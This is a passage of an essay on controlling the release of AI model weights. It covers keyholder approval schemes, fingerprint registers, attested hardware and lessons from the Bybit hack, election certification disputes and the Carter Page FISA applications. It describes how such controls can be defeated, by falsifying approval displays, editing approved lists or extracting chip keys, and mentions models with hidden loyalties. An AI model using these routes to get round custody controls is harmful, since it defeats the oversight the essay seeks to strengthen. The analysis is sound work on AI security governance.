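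The company would take the fingerprint after training and record it in a register, next to a description of the model. Each request would include the fingerprint. At release, the machine that unlocks the file would compute the fingerprint again and stop if the two differed. Without this step, the keyholders might approve the release of an old model while a technician handed over the newest one.

A fingerprint match shows only that the file is the one in the register. If somebody had entered the guardrail-free model as "standard version, with refusals", it would still match. The people who test a model should therefore write its description, without the requester's involvement. In the example request, if engineers still have to strip out the guardrails between 18:00 and midnight, the file doesn't exist yet when the form arrives. The keyholders would have to wait for the finished model before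 they could approve its fingerprint.

Expiry is a weaker safeguard for weights than for wiretap keys. Clipper's decrypting device was supposed to lose its ability to use a key when the wiretap ended. An expiry date on a release of weights can prevent copying after that date, but it can't erase copies already made on ordinary machines.

### Who is stopped, and who isn't

If keyholders make these checks properly, the phone call will stop an impostor using the chief executive's account, and an engineer acting alone will be stopped for lack of an authorization record and three approvals. The checks will also prevent undocumented copies from leaving the locked store, so if the model turns up somewhere unexpected, the company will have a short list of releases to investigate.

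The six checks will not stop a chief executive who has real authority and lies about the purpose. If the example request is a pretext for getting a private copy, it can still pass all of them.

Keyholders who check procedure also won't stop somebody who controls the records they check against. The list of approved destinations, the register of fingerprints and the list of people who may countersign are as much a part of the procedure as the rules. A chief executive who can add a cluster to the approved list at 17:30 can ask for the weights to be sent there at 18:00 without deceiving anybody. If changes to the procedure require the keyholders' consent, changes to these records should too. Otherwise the requester can edit the records without changing the rules.

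### Three signatures on a false display

Keyholders can also follow the procedure and approve something they have never seen. On the night of 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, logged on to approve a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. Bybit let no single person carry out such a transfer, so he and two other executives had to sign, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), which reprints a *New York Times* report. Half an hour later his chief financial officer called to say that all the ether, the currency in the account, was gone. North Korean hackers had stolen about $1.5 billion, in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

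Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the attack. Bybit managed the account through a website run by another company, Safe. The hackers broke into a Safe developer's computer and planted code that acted only when Bybit's signers used the site. When a signer approved the transfer, the code substituted a different transaction for signature. It then restored the real transaction, attached the signature for the false one, and passed both on to the other signers. They presumably saw the same routine transfer on their screens, but the transaction they signed replaced the program that controlled the account with the hackers' own.

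Signers like these usually confirm a transaction on a small separate device that holds their signing key. This should have exposed the trick, but the device would have shown either data that a person can't read or, on some models, no details at all. An expert might have noticed that one field gave the wrong type of operation. Even that would not have proved that the transaction was fraudulent, because Bybit had deliberately carried out a similar operation in January.

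Bybit's three signers all gave genuine signatures, but they relied on the same website to see what they were signing, so the hackers only had to falsify that website. Asking the signers to judge legitimacy would not have helped, because the screen showed a transfer of the company's own money between its own accounts, which any sensible person would have approved.

Security specialists have proposed several remedies. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers compute the transaction's fingerprint on a separate, secured computer and compare it byte by byte with the one on the signing device. The security firm concedes that it worked from outside knowledge and may have some of Bybit's practices wrong. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* suggests delaying large withdrawals and simulating a transaction before anyone signs, so that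 the signers can see where the money would go. Rivas and his co-authors would add an internal service that tests each transaction against rules set in advance.

A keyholder can't read a file of model weights any more than Bybit's signers could read the raw transaction, and nobody can simply recall weights or funds once they have been sent. If all five keyholders see requests on an approval page that the company's own engineers maintain, whoever controls that page can display "standard model, to the agency's cluster" and collect signatures for sending the guardrail-free model somewhere else. At Bybit a foreign hacker controlled the display, but at an AI company it could be someone who reports to the requester.

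Each keyholder therefore needs her own device, with software that the company can't change without her knowledge. The device should show her, in readable form, the model's description and fingerprint, the destination and the expiry time, and it should sign exactly what it shows. She also needs to get the correct fingerprint from somewhere other than the approval page. A member of the team that tested the model could read it to her over the phone, much as Verisign's representative can do for the Crypto Officers.

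### Letting hardware release the key

A keyholder with no discretion has little power to abuse, but for the same reason a machine could do much of her job. Computers compare fingerprints, dates and serial numbers faster than people do, and they don't make mistakes out of boredom.

The Weight Custody Manifest, a recent standard, does some of this. OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads on hardware that hides them from its operators, released it in September 2026. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The weights travel encrypted, and the receiving machine must prove that it meets the model builder's conditions before it can decrypt them. The machine first requests a single-use challenge from a server called a key broker. Its processors reply with signed evidence that ties the challenge to the exact software they are running.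 The broker checks that the signatures are valid and recent and that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them. If anything doesn't match, it withholds the decryption key. Otherwise, it sends the key in a form that only this workload can open.

In the example request, this would be much better than handing over an ordinary copy. The cluster would have to identify itself and its software before it could use the model, and the company could withdraw access if the conditions changed. The conditions could also require the software to keep logs.

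The public demonstration falls well short of proving that the standard can do this. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers in commercial data centres. The version that anyone can download runs the broker and the receiving machine as one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the cryptographic verification of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation when a large model runs. The hardware approach also has a weakness that no software test can remove. An attacker who extracts a chip's secret signing key can produce valid evidence, and researchers have documented physical attacks on chips of this type.

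Specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treated such hardware as important and unfinished. The paper drew on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and other fields to rank what AI security most needs. Hardware that protects models while they run came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth.

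Better chips would not settle who sets the conditions for releasing the key. OPAQUE designed its standard to protect a model's builder from the builder's customers, and the builder signs the conditions. If the builder's chief executive can get new conditions signed that name a private cluster, the hardware will verify that cluster and send it the key. Keyholders could therefore approve each set of conditions instead of each release, and the machines could enforce the approved conditions.

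A person can still help at the moment of release by being physically present. A log looks the same whether a test passed on invented evidence or on real chips, but a witness standing next to the cluster can read its serial numbers and see whether anyone has opened the case. If she doesn't work for the company, outsiders also have more reason to trust her account than the company's.

Publishing the records lets people who weren't in the room check the procedure too. The page for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026), held in February, has the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system with its fingerprint. An AI company could not publish nearly as much about a classified customer, but it could publish the number of releases each quarter, and outside keyholders could say whether that number matched their own records. Hiding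 a release would then require several of them to lie.

The keyholder's other contribution is noticing events that nobody planned for. In LACNIC's *DNS Root Key Signing* (2025), a Crypto Officer writes that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in his two years in the role without an exception to the script, so even a rehearsed routine regularly departs from its written steps. The examples of unplanned events in IANA's 2022 procedure are breakdowns of equipment, software, cards and safes, so they don't prove that a witness would catch a dishonest insider. But in an unforeseen situation, software either stops or carries on as programmed, and carrying on can be disastrous during an attack.

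A keyholder who notices something odd must be allowed to act on it. At the root ceremonies, the administrator alone decides how to handle an exception, after consulting an internal witness. Packet Clearing House has run similar ceremonies, and under its script anyone who notices a problem should interrupt at once, and the participants agree on a solution before they continue. That rule suits model weights better, because the administrator would be an employee and the requester might be the administrator's boss. Because the script provides for interruptions, a keyholder who checks only procedure can interrupt without having to judge the purpose of the release. For example, she might notice that somebody added the cluster to the approved list earlier that day, and halt the release until someone other than the chief executive explained the change. The script would also have to name someone to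 decide when the keyholders can't agree, because otherwise any one of them could block the release indefinitely.

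## How a keyholder would judge legitimacy, and whether any should

A keyholder with the right to interrupt can stop a release that departs from procedure, but she has no grounds to stop one that follows procedure and has a bad purpose. Only a keyholder who judges legitimacy could do that. "Is this legitimate?" is too vague to help her much, especially when the chief executive is waiting, so she needs questions that somebody can answer.

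### Six questions

A keyholder can ask directly about authority, purpose and scope, which are three of the four conditions for a legitimate request. Asking is little help with the fourth, a true description, because a requester who lied in the description would lie again when asked. To test the description, she has to check sources a liar would rather avoid, such as logs at the destination and people outside his control who know about the request.

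| Question | Counts for the request | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority: which written rule lets this person ask for this release? | A policy or board resolution that names the role and the kind of release. | The requester's seniority is the only answer. |
| Purpose: is the use on the company's list of permitted purposes? | A specific use, such as testing a named customer's network for flaws. | "Special projects." |
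| Scope: would anything smaller do the job? | A reason why monitored access or a weaker model would fail. | Nobody has considered anything smaller. |
| Safeguards: what will limit and record the model's use at the destination? | Logs that the requester can't edit and someone outside the project reads. | A private cluster without logs. |
| Witnesses: who else has been told? | Someone who doesn't answer to the requester, such as the board's chair, confirms knowing about it. | Only the requester's subordinates know. |
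| Recent changes: has anyone altered the rules, the approved lists or the group of keyholders? | No, or people independent of the requester approved the change. | The requester made a change this week. |

Written rules make the questions about authority and purpose much easier to answer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies adopt "internal usage policies" that specify which employees may use their most advanced models, and for what. Security researchers might have full access, for example, while the sales team has little or none. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable. An independent board would first decide whether the company may use a model internally, then write the policy for it.

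With such a policy, a keyholder could look up whether a requester's role and purpose qualify. The proposal covers use inside the company, so copies that leave the company would need a separate list. The board's independence also depends on its legal position. Stix and colleagues concede that an outside board may fail if others can disband or overrule it, and they cite the fate of OpenAI's previous board.

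### Forethought's rules for legitimate use

The fullest published starting point for a list of permitted purposes is a set of eight candidate rules in Forethought's paper on coups. Under these rules, AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around an AI company's security or plant hidden loyalties in a model. Governments should not use AI for partisan ends. Several officials should share control of military AI, and the military should not depend on a single AI developer for it. Developing weapons with AI should require substantial government oversight. Powerful hacking abilities should first be used to secure critical systems, and several people should monitor their use. Many people should have access to general abilities such as strategy, so that no small group has them to itself.

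Forethought wrote these rules for training models and for government contracts, and says it is unsure which would work best. They also suit a keyholder, because most of them depend on who controls a system and who oversees it, which she can find out more easily than a motive. If the chief executive wants a model for weapons research, Forethought would want both the legislature and the executive branch to oversee the work, and would not let a private company or a handful of officials do it alone. The keyholder can ask which legislative committee knows about the project and then call the committee's office.

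The rule about sharing gives the keyholder a less obvious test, which is to ask who else will have the model. Forethought suggests that if the company doesn't make such abilities public, trusted parties such as the board, auditors and legislators should get the same access as its executives. If only one executive's staff will have the model, that is a warning sign even when the stated purpose is harmless. Forethought also says that AI in a private company shouldn't help executives weaken the board's or the shareholders' oversight of them. A request for a model to search the directors' messages before a vote on the chief executive's future would fail for that reason alone.

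### Where reasonable keyholders would disagree

Requests for security research look the hardest to judge, but the keyholder can often avoid the hard part. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research and development. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that insiders may build these models as well as use them. A request for a model without guardrails can therefore be routine. Its purpose may also be impossible to classify, because patching a vulnerability and exploiting it both require finding it first.

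Forethought thinks it would be hard to write a rule separating honest from dishonest attempts to train models without guardrails. It suggests allowing such work by default, logging it and later comparing it with the person's official duties, or else requiring several people to sign off. A later review comes too late for a copy that has left the company. But the keyholder can ask why the work can't run on the company's own monitored machines. If there is no good reason, she can refuse the copy without stopping the research or judging the researcher's intent.

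Lobbying is harder to judge because it is lawful. Suppose a legislature is considering a bill to regulate AI companies, and the chief executive wants the company's best unreleased model on a separate cluster so the policy team can use it to plan a campaign against the bill. One keyholder may see a business defending its interests, as businesses routinely do. Another may object that the model is far better at strategy and persuasion than anything the bill's supporters can use. The six answers won't settle which keyholder is right. Forethought observes that there is no sharp line between some misuse of AI and legal activity such as lobbying, and that the pattern may emerge only over many sessions. A keyholder sees a single request, so people who review logs are more likely to notice the pattern.

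A keyholder may never learn the purpose of secret government work. She could reasonably decide that an elected government's word is enough, since it has a public mandate and she doesn't. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives reasons to want more than that. Contracts often require AI companies to keep no data, legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check on military and intelligence work, and AI may replace officials who might have refused an unlawful order. A keyholder persuaded by this would want a court, a legislative committee or an inspector to confirm that it knew about the work. That could take weeks, and the agency might break the law by telling her whom to ask.

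Forethought's main advice on ambiguous cases is to work hard to find them in advance, including absurd ones, and to test the rules against them. Keyholders could do this on a small scale by deciding fifty invented requests together. They would still disagree about some, but the company could then clarify its list of permitted purposes before a real request arrives.

### The argument for letting keyholders judge

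The argument for giving keyholders discretion is that the most dangerous requester may control the procedure. If so, following the procedure is weak evidence that a request is legitimate, so someone must be able to refuse a compliant request because of its substance.

Political history gives the first premise some support. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with a co-author of Forethought's paper, contrasts military coups with executive coups. In a military coup, officers seize power suddenly and illegally. In an executive coup, a leader already in office fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law step by step until no check remains. Davidson's main example is Venezuela. He says it was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-20th century but that most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. As the law changed, an official who obeyed only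 the current rules would have had less and less reason to refuse the government anything.

A chief executive may be able to change a company's access policy far more easily than a president can change a constitution. But the premise is only that the requester may control the procedure, and a company can take that control away from its chief executive by requiring the keyholders to consent to amendments or by having an independent board write the policy. The premise also doesn't apply to foreign hackers or dishonest engineers, who may be just as dangerous but have to get past rules that other people wrote.

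Some invented numbers illustrate the second premise. Suppose 95 percent of honest requests arrive with every step complete, but only 5 percent of dishonest ones do, because most impostors can't get the countersignature. A complete request is then strong evidence of honesty, since it cuts the odds of dishonesty to about one nineteenth of what they were. Now suppose dishonest requesters can order a subordinate to countersign, or can delete the step. All their requests will arrive complete, and the keyholder will learn almost nothing from completeness. The procedure is still worth having because it stops everyone who lacks that control. It also regains some value as evidence if the rules are old and unchanged, so the keyholder should ask about recent changes.

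If both premises hold, someone outside the requester's control should examine the substance of a request, but that person need not be a keyholder. A director, a regulator or a judge could do it, and keyholders could check only that he or she had approved the request. Keyholders are the right people for the job only if they can separate good requests from bad ones more reliably than the procedure does, and only if they are independent. If the chief executive appoints them and can dismiss them, the first premise applies to them as much as to the form.

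The best recent example of people refusing orders because they judged them illegitimate comes from South Korea, where various military commanders did so during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Forethought believes this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. The example shows that people inside a chain of command can sometimes recognise an illegitimate order and refuse it. But the commanders were responding to a public crisis, and a keyholder reviewing a request for classified work would have much less information.

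### The argument against

Keyholders who can refuse requests can use that power to bargain for other things. Suppose three of the five keyholders agree to refuse every request until the company cancels a project they dislike. The project may deserve to be cancelled, but the keyholders are now running part of the company, which nobody appointed them to do. Outsiders can also buy refusals. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could break up a session of parliament by objecting, and neighbouring powers bribed deputies to object.

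A quorum of three out of five is safer than that, because blocking a release normally takes three refusals. But if two keyholders are ill or travelling, the other three must all approve, so a single refusal blocks the release.

Keyholders also have no public mandate. A government answers to voters and a chief executive to a board, at least in principle, but a keyholder who answered to either might not be independent enough to do her job. If an elected government needs a model for lawful national defence, it is hard to justify letting three private citizens refuse. Some refusals will be mistakes. For example, a hospital network under attack may not get the tool its defenders asked for, and the keyholders may never learn what happened to the hospitals.

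Forethought wants strong checks on AI executives, but it recognises a similar danger in committees. It warned against training AI systems to defer completely to a committee that interprets their rules, "since that could allow the committee to stage a coup!" Five people who can only withhold a file are much less dangerous than a committee commanding superhuman AI, but they may not face the limit that Forethought says makes courts safer. If a court's rulings were unreasonable enough, officials and soldiers would stop going along with them, whereas a cryptographic lock stays shut however unreasonable the refusal is, unless the scheme provides a way to override it.

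### Officials who would not certify

American elections have tested this disagreement. After the polls close, local officials add up the returns and certify the total. According to Newsday, certification became politically contentious when Donald Trump tried to overturn his defeat in the 2020 presidential election. Since then, some local officials have refused to certify results.

One of them was Julie Adams, a Republican nominee on the elections board of Fulton County, Georgia. Shortly before the March 2024 presidential primary, she asked for a range of election records. She considered the response inadequate and voted against certifying the results, and in May she abstained on the results of another primary. She then sued for a declaration that certifying was discretionary. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, supporters of her position argued that board members swear an oath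 to ensure that results are correct, so it makes no sense to require them to certify results they doubt. A conscientious keyholder could similarly object to being required to approve a request that seemed illegitimate.

In October 2024, Judge Robert McBurney of Fulton County Superior Court rejected this claim in *Adams v. Fulton County*. He found that an election official has discretion over many things, including where and how to count, but that certification is a ministerial duty with a fixed deadline. If a precinct reports more votes than voters, she must investigate, and she may correct basic errors of addition. If she suspects fraud, she must report it to the district attorney and certify anyway. Losing candidates and voters can then contest the election in open court, where the other side can answer the accusation. McBurney wrote that if officials could play "investigator, prosecutor,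 jury, and judge", they could silence voters.

He also cited a 1947 dispute over who would be governor of Georgia. Eugene Talmadge had won the election but died before taking office. The state legislature, whose job was to certify the result, declared that no "person" had won a majority because Talmadge was dead, and made his son governor. Georgia's Supreme Court reversed this, holding that the duty to certify gave the legislature no discretion to exclude votes.

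Meanwhile, the State Election Board had tried to introduce discretion through a rule requiring local boards to conduct a "reasonable inquiry" before certifying. Experts warned that such a vague inquiry could run past the deadlines and disrupt the election, according to ProPublica. The Georgia Supreme Court struck the rule down in June 2025, along with one that let board members examine all election documents before certifying, as State Court Report's *Republican National Committee v. Eternal Vigilance Action, Inc* describes. A month later, in *Adams v. Fulton County* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals upheld Adams's duty to certify. It also sent back the part of McBurney's order promising officials the information they needed, because the law gives officials a right to examine documents only in narrow circumstances.

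The conflict then moved to board appointments. The Republican Party nominated Adams for another term, a trial court ordered the county commissioners to seat her, and they appealed (*Fulton County Board of Commissioners v. Fulton County Republican Party*, Georgia Court of Appeals, 2026). If keyholders have discretion, or people only believe they do, the company should expect similar fights over appointments.

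Congress removed the vice president's discretion at the other end of the process, the count of electoral votes. In January 2021 Trump pressed Vice President Mike Pence, who was presiding over the count, to reject votes from states that Trump had lost. Pence declined, but the governing statute, from 1887, was badly drafted. The Electoral Count Reform Act of 2022 states that the vice president has "solely ministerial duties" at the count, such as opening the envelopes, and no power to settle disputes about electors alone. It raised the number of members needed to force a debate on an objection from one in each chamber to a fifth of each. It also provided for three federal judges to hear a candidate's challenge to a state's certificate quickly. The Act left the judgment to the courts and to Congress as a whole.

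### Why opponents of power grabs wanted less discretion

People who worry about a chief executive taking a model's weights want keyholders who can refuse. Many people who worried about a stolen election had similar fears, but their situation was different, and they wanted officials to be required to certify the results. The League of Women Voters, for example, argued that discretionary certification could disenfranchise voters and cause disruption.

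An election official can help the losing side by withholding a signature, even if there was no fraud. If enough officials delay for long enough, the winner may not take office on time, or the decision may pass to a body that favours someone else. Refusing can therefore be part of a power grab. But with model weights, the person trying to gain power usually needs a keyholder's approval, so a refusal leaves him where he was.

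Elections also have a settled public rule that the candidate with the most lawful votes wins the office, and the voters and the winner have a right to have the result certified. Nobody normally has a right to a copy of a company's model. The rules on permitted purposes may be vague, secret or written by the chief executive, and a keyholder's judgment is worth more when there is no good rule to apply.

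The most important difference is whether a mistake can be corrected. If an official certifies a fraudulent count, a court can later hear a challenge and change the result, but a court can't retrieve weights that someone has copied. A mistaken refusal by the keyholders is easier to correct than a mistaken approval, because the requester can usually come back with better evidence. It is therefore generally safer for keyholders to resolve disputes before approving a request, even though in elections it is safer to certify on time and resolve disputes later.

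These differences depend on the request, however. Suppose the board wants to give an outside auditor a copy so that she can look for hidden loyalties in the model, but the chief executive, who already uses it freely on the company's machines, would prefer that she didn't get one. The chief executive gains from inaction, and keyholders loyal to him could protect him by refusing. If a court has ordered the company to hand over a copy, a judge has also already applied a settled rule. The lesson from elections applies in cases like these. Once a court or another independent body has established that someone is entitled to a copy, keyholders should check that the order is genuine and then release the weights.

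Colorado limits the damage in another way, by letting a majority of a county's canvass board certify the results, so one member can't block them. Georgia instead gives every board member a duty to certify. *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Republicans in six Colorado counties refused to certify the November 2026 midterms. The refusals made no difference, and the state had certified the election by the end of the month. A quorum of keyholders can likewise proceed despite one refusal, unless too many others are absent or refuse out of a shared loyalty.

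Some of the refusals were hard to defend. The Republican representative in Arapahoe County gave no public reason, and when asked about an earlier refusal, he had replied, "I don't need to give you an answer." But David Brown, a Republican in Boulder County, made a complaint that designers of keyholder schemes should take seriously. He did not claim any evidence of wrongdoing. "Certification implies confidence," he said. "Confidence implies verification." His board could not check the software, the signatures or the ballots' chain of custody, yet its certification might lead the public to think it had.

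The elections director in Arapahoe County, commenting on the refusal there, said that the board's job was to verify the accuracy of the results and that the concerns he had heard went beyond it. If Boulder's board has the same procedural duty, either widening that duty or narrowing the statement its members sign would meet Brown's complaint. A company can easily narrow the statement its procedural keyholders sign. Instead of "I approve this release", it could read "I confirmed the identities, the authorization, the destination and the fingerprint, and I did not assess the purpose." The company would then find it harder to cite five signatures as proof that five people had thought the release was a good idea.

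### Is a power to refuse really weaker?

Defenders of discretion argue that it doesn't make keyholders too powerful. A keyholder who judges legitimacy can refuse to let the weights be moved, but she can't train a model, choose its customers or send it anywhere herself. If she is corrupt or foolish, the company loses a deal or some time, whereas a corrupt chief executive with a private copy of the weights could do lasting harm.

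This reply is good when the status quo is harmless, but it fails in the auditor's case and does little to reassure the hospital network. It also assumes that keyholders will refuse for the reason they give. A keyholder who says "not until you dismiss the head of research" is using a refusal to make something happen, and she can get a lot of what she wants that way if releases matter enough to the company.

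In the key-sharing scheme, any three keyholders can combine their shares and reconstruct the key without a request from anyone. If they can also get the encrypted file, they can take the weights for themselves. To limit keyholders to blocking access, the company must keep the file out of their reach or make unlocking it also require something they don't have, such as a separate key held by the company.

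These arguments support a narrow form of discretion. A judging keyholder could refuse a copy to which nobody has an established right, but she would have to say in writing which of the six answers was missing or bad. Disagreeing with the company's list of permitted purposes would not count. Amanda Gonzalez, the clerk of Jefferson County in Colorado, similarly distinguished between disagreeing with election law and finding a problem with the results. Other people could then review the keyholder's reason, and a scheme with delays and a route of appeal could correct some bad refusals. This would stop a keyholder from blocking a release without giving a reason, though she could still hide a bad motive behind a plausible one.

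### The example request

The chief executive's request does poorly if judged by its form alone. The head of security's countersignature shows that a second person agreed, but the keyholders need to see a rule that lets the chief executive send a guardrail-free model outside the company. If only the board can authorize that, the request fails until the board does so. The phrase "classified government work" identifies a kind of customer but not how it would use the model. The agency may be unable to describe the operation, but it might be able to confirm a category from the company's list, such as defending its own networks against an attack.

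The question about scope is likely to be the most useful. If a monitored exemption on the company's machines is enough, the keyholders have nothing to approve. If the hostile code is too secret to send to the company, the keyholders should ask whether a copy of the model with most of its guardrails in place would be enough.

A separate cluster can still be supervised. Even if the contract forbids the company to keep any data, the agency can keep logs on its own premises, and an official from outside the project can read them. The keyholders should ask for that official's name and call the official through the agency's switchboard. They should also ask whether the board's chair knows about the request. The head of security is a weak witness because the person in that job probably reports to the chief executive. Someone should also check when the cluster was added to the approved list. If it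 has been on the list since the agency signed its contract in the spring, that supports the request. If someone added it at 17:30, the keyholders need to know who did it and why.

If the answers are good, three keyholders could approve the release before midnight. If the request is a pretext, the chief executive now has to produce a real official, a real contract and a log that someone else will read. An accomplice at the agency might supply all of these, and the keyholders would then approve a bad request after a careful review. But the accomplice is one more person who could refuse to help or talk about it later.

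The decision is difficult if, at 23:30, the agency's duty officer will neither confirm nor deny anything and the chief executive says that people are in danger. Under the narrow form of discretion, the keyholders should refuse, and they can state exactly which answers they lack. The agency could supply those answers and ask again in the morning, but if the emergency was real, the attack might be over by then.

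## The information and expertise a real review needs

By 23:30 the keyholders know which answers they lack, but most of what they do know came from the chief executive's office. Almost every approval system has this problem. The person who wants approval usually writes the account that others use to decide, because he knows the facts and they don't. He can mislead them without lying if he leaves out the engineer who objected and the smaller model that would have been enough. Omissions are harder to question than statements because a keyholder has to suspect an omission before she can ask about it.

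### What she would need to see

Five kinds of record would help her most. A dishonest chief executive could falsify some of them much more easily than others.

| What she needs | How the chief executive could falsify it | A safer source |
|---|---|---|
| **Model version and known capabilities** | Have someone write a mild summary of alarming test results. | The full results, sent by the team that ran the tests. |
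| **Destination and its monitoring** | Describe logging that nobody has switched on. | Someone at the site who doesn't work for him, or signed evidence from the machines. |
| **Intended users** | List reputable people and add others later. | The customer's own list of accounts. |
| **Earlier grants** | Edit the log, if the company holds the only copy. | The keyholders' own copies. |
| **Dissent inside the company** | Leave it out, or make people afraid to voice it. | Staff who can reach the keyholders without going through a manager. |

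The keyholders can themselves protect the record of earlier grants if each keeps a signed copy of every request and its outcome. They would then notice a requester who was refused for one purpose and came back with another.

Dissent is harder to collect, because the chief executive can end the careers of the engineers who might object. In the example request, the engineers who have to strip the guardrails from the model would know by early evening what he wanted, and one of them might think it was wrong. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a similar problem. An employee who disagrees about safety can take it to a panel of three people, ideally from outside her chain of command and with expertise in the subject. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting a surrogate present the case so that the dissenter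 can stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. In the example, a surrogate could phone a keyholder at 20:00 and tell her that two engineers had refused to do the work.

### The Carter Page applications

A keyholder without any of these records is in much the same position as the judges who let the FBI monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

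The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the US government may secretly monitor people it suspects of working for a foreign power. Congress created the court in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. Its members are federal judges with life tenure, so no official who wants a surveillance order can dismiss them. The court normally hears only the government, since telling the target would defeat the purpose. It therefore holds the government to a heightened duty of candour, which includes disclosing facts that hurt its case.

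In October 2016 the FBI told the court there was probable cause to believe Page was an agent of Russia. A judge approved the surveillance, and three other judges each approved a renewal in 2017. Lawyers at the FBI and the Justice Department had reviewed every application, and senior officials had signed each one.

Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's Inspector General, published an investigation of these applications in December 2019 that found "at least 17 significant errors or omissions", as quoted in National Review. Seven were in the first application, and ten more were in the renewals. For example, another government agency had told the FBI that Page was its approved contact from 2008 to 2013 and had reported to it on his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI cited one of those dealings as a ground for suspicion without telling the court about his relationship with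 the agency.

The FBI also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, who wrote that Page had acted as a go-between for Russia and Paul Manafort, the campaign's former chairman. The application left out Page's statement to an FBI informant that he had never met Manafort. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted parts of the reports. Two later renewals described the source as truthful and cooperative but did not mention the contradictions.

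Before the last renewal, an FBI agent asked whether Page had been a source for the other agency. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into an email from that agency and later pleaded guilty to doing so. The court demanded details of other matters the lawyer had worked on, as Ahl (2019) reports in *FISA Court Order Seeks Information About FBI Lawyer's Misconduct*.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court complained in its *Misc. 19-02 Order* (2019) that FBI staff had withheld information detrimental to their case. It said it could not ensure that surveillance had a sufficient factual basis without complete and accurate filings. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had not established probable cause.

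The four judges had the independence that designers of keyholder schemes want, but it did not help them because nothing in the files pointed to what was missing. The extra signatures did not help much either, because everyone who signed was relying on the same few investigators. According to the passage that National Review quotes, the FBI team had failed to give Justice Department officials significant information too. In the example request, the head of security's countersignature is equally weak if he or she heard about the agency's emergency only from the chief executive.

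The Washington Examiner's *DOJ inspector general finds 17 'significant errors or omissions'* reports Horowitz's conclusions that the FBI had enough reason to open its investigation and that political bias had not influenced that decision. He found no plot, but he also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors in the applications. Investigators convinced of their case may leave out facts that weaken it without meaning to deceive anyone, and a chief executive in a hurry may do the same.

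His office then audited 29 other applications. *Justice Department Inspector General Finds Broader Pattern of Errors in FISA Applications* (Setzer, 2020) reports that the supporting files for four were missing and that the other 25 contained errors or inadequately supported facts. According to emptywheel's *DOJ's Accounting of Its FISA Errors* (2020), the Justice Department replied that the audit had found errors where there were none. A gap in a supporting file doesn't prove that the judge should have refused the application. So the Page case shows that independent judges can approve a bad application when only one side supplies the facts, but not how often they do.

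### Someone to argue the other side

Since 2015, the court has had a panel of cleared outsiders, mostly lawyers, whom it can appoint to advise it and to argue for privacy and civil liberties. Under the law, the court is mainly supposed to appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, and no panel member took part in the Page applications. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to have the court use these outsiders more often, including in cases involving political campaigns, but the bill never became law.

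An advocate might have asked whether Page had ever helped another agency. But she would have depended on the FBI for the answer, and the FBI's own agent got a false answer to nearly the same question. Horowitz's staff found the omissions because they could read the FBI's records. They reviewed more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews, and the investigation took more than a year and a half.

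Keyholders could appoint one person to argue against every request for weights, which would at least ensure that somebody looked for omissions. The advocate would need the right to open the company's records and phone its staff without asking the requester. Otherwise she would be arguing from the same form as everyone else. She could also call the customer named on the form. The court's advocates lack that advantage because the FBI can't ask the target of secret surveillance for his side of the story.

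### Boards that know more than the sponsor

Organisers of clinical trials often give reviewers better information than the sponsor has. In many large drug trials, the patients, their doctors and the company paying for the trial don't know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. A data monitoring board, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, has access to that information. During the trial, an independent statistician sends the board the results for each group, and the board advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

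In 1989 the board of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recommended taking patients off two heart drugs. Many doctors had been prescribing the drugs because they believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. In the final count, 63 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 in a placebo group of about the same size.

A board can also contradict a sponsor's public account. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective in a trial run mainly in the United States. The trial's board, which had seen newer results, told the company and American health officials that the announcement might rest on outdated data. The officials published the board's concern within a day, and later that week the company revised the figure to 76 percent. The correction was small, but the board could prompt it because it didn't rely on the company's announcement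 for its information.

A company could give its keyholders the same advantage for anything that can be measured. The testing team could send its results to the keyholders and the executives at the same time, and the machines at a destination could send logs directly to the keyholders. But a requester's purpose can't be measured, so no statistician could supply the chief executive's real reasons. Trial boards are also less independent than they may sound, because they usually only advise, and the sponsor often appoints and pays them.

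### What AI companies have let outsiders see

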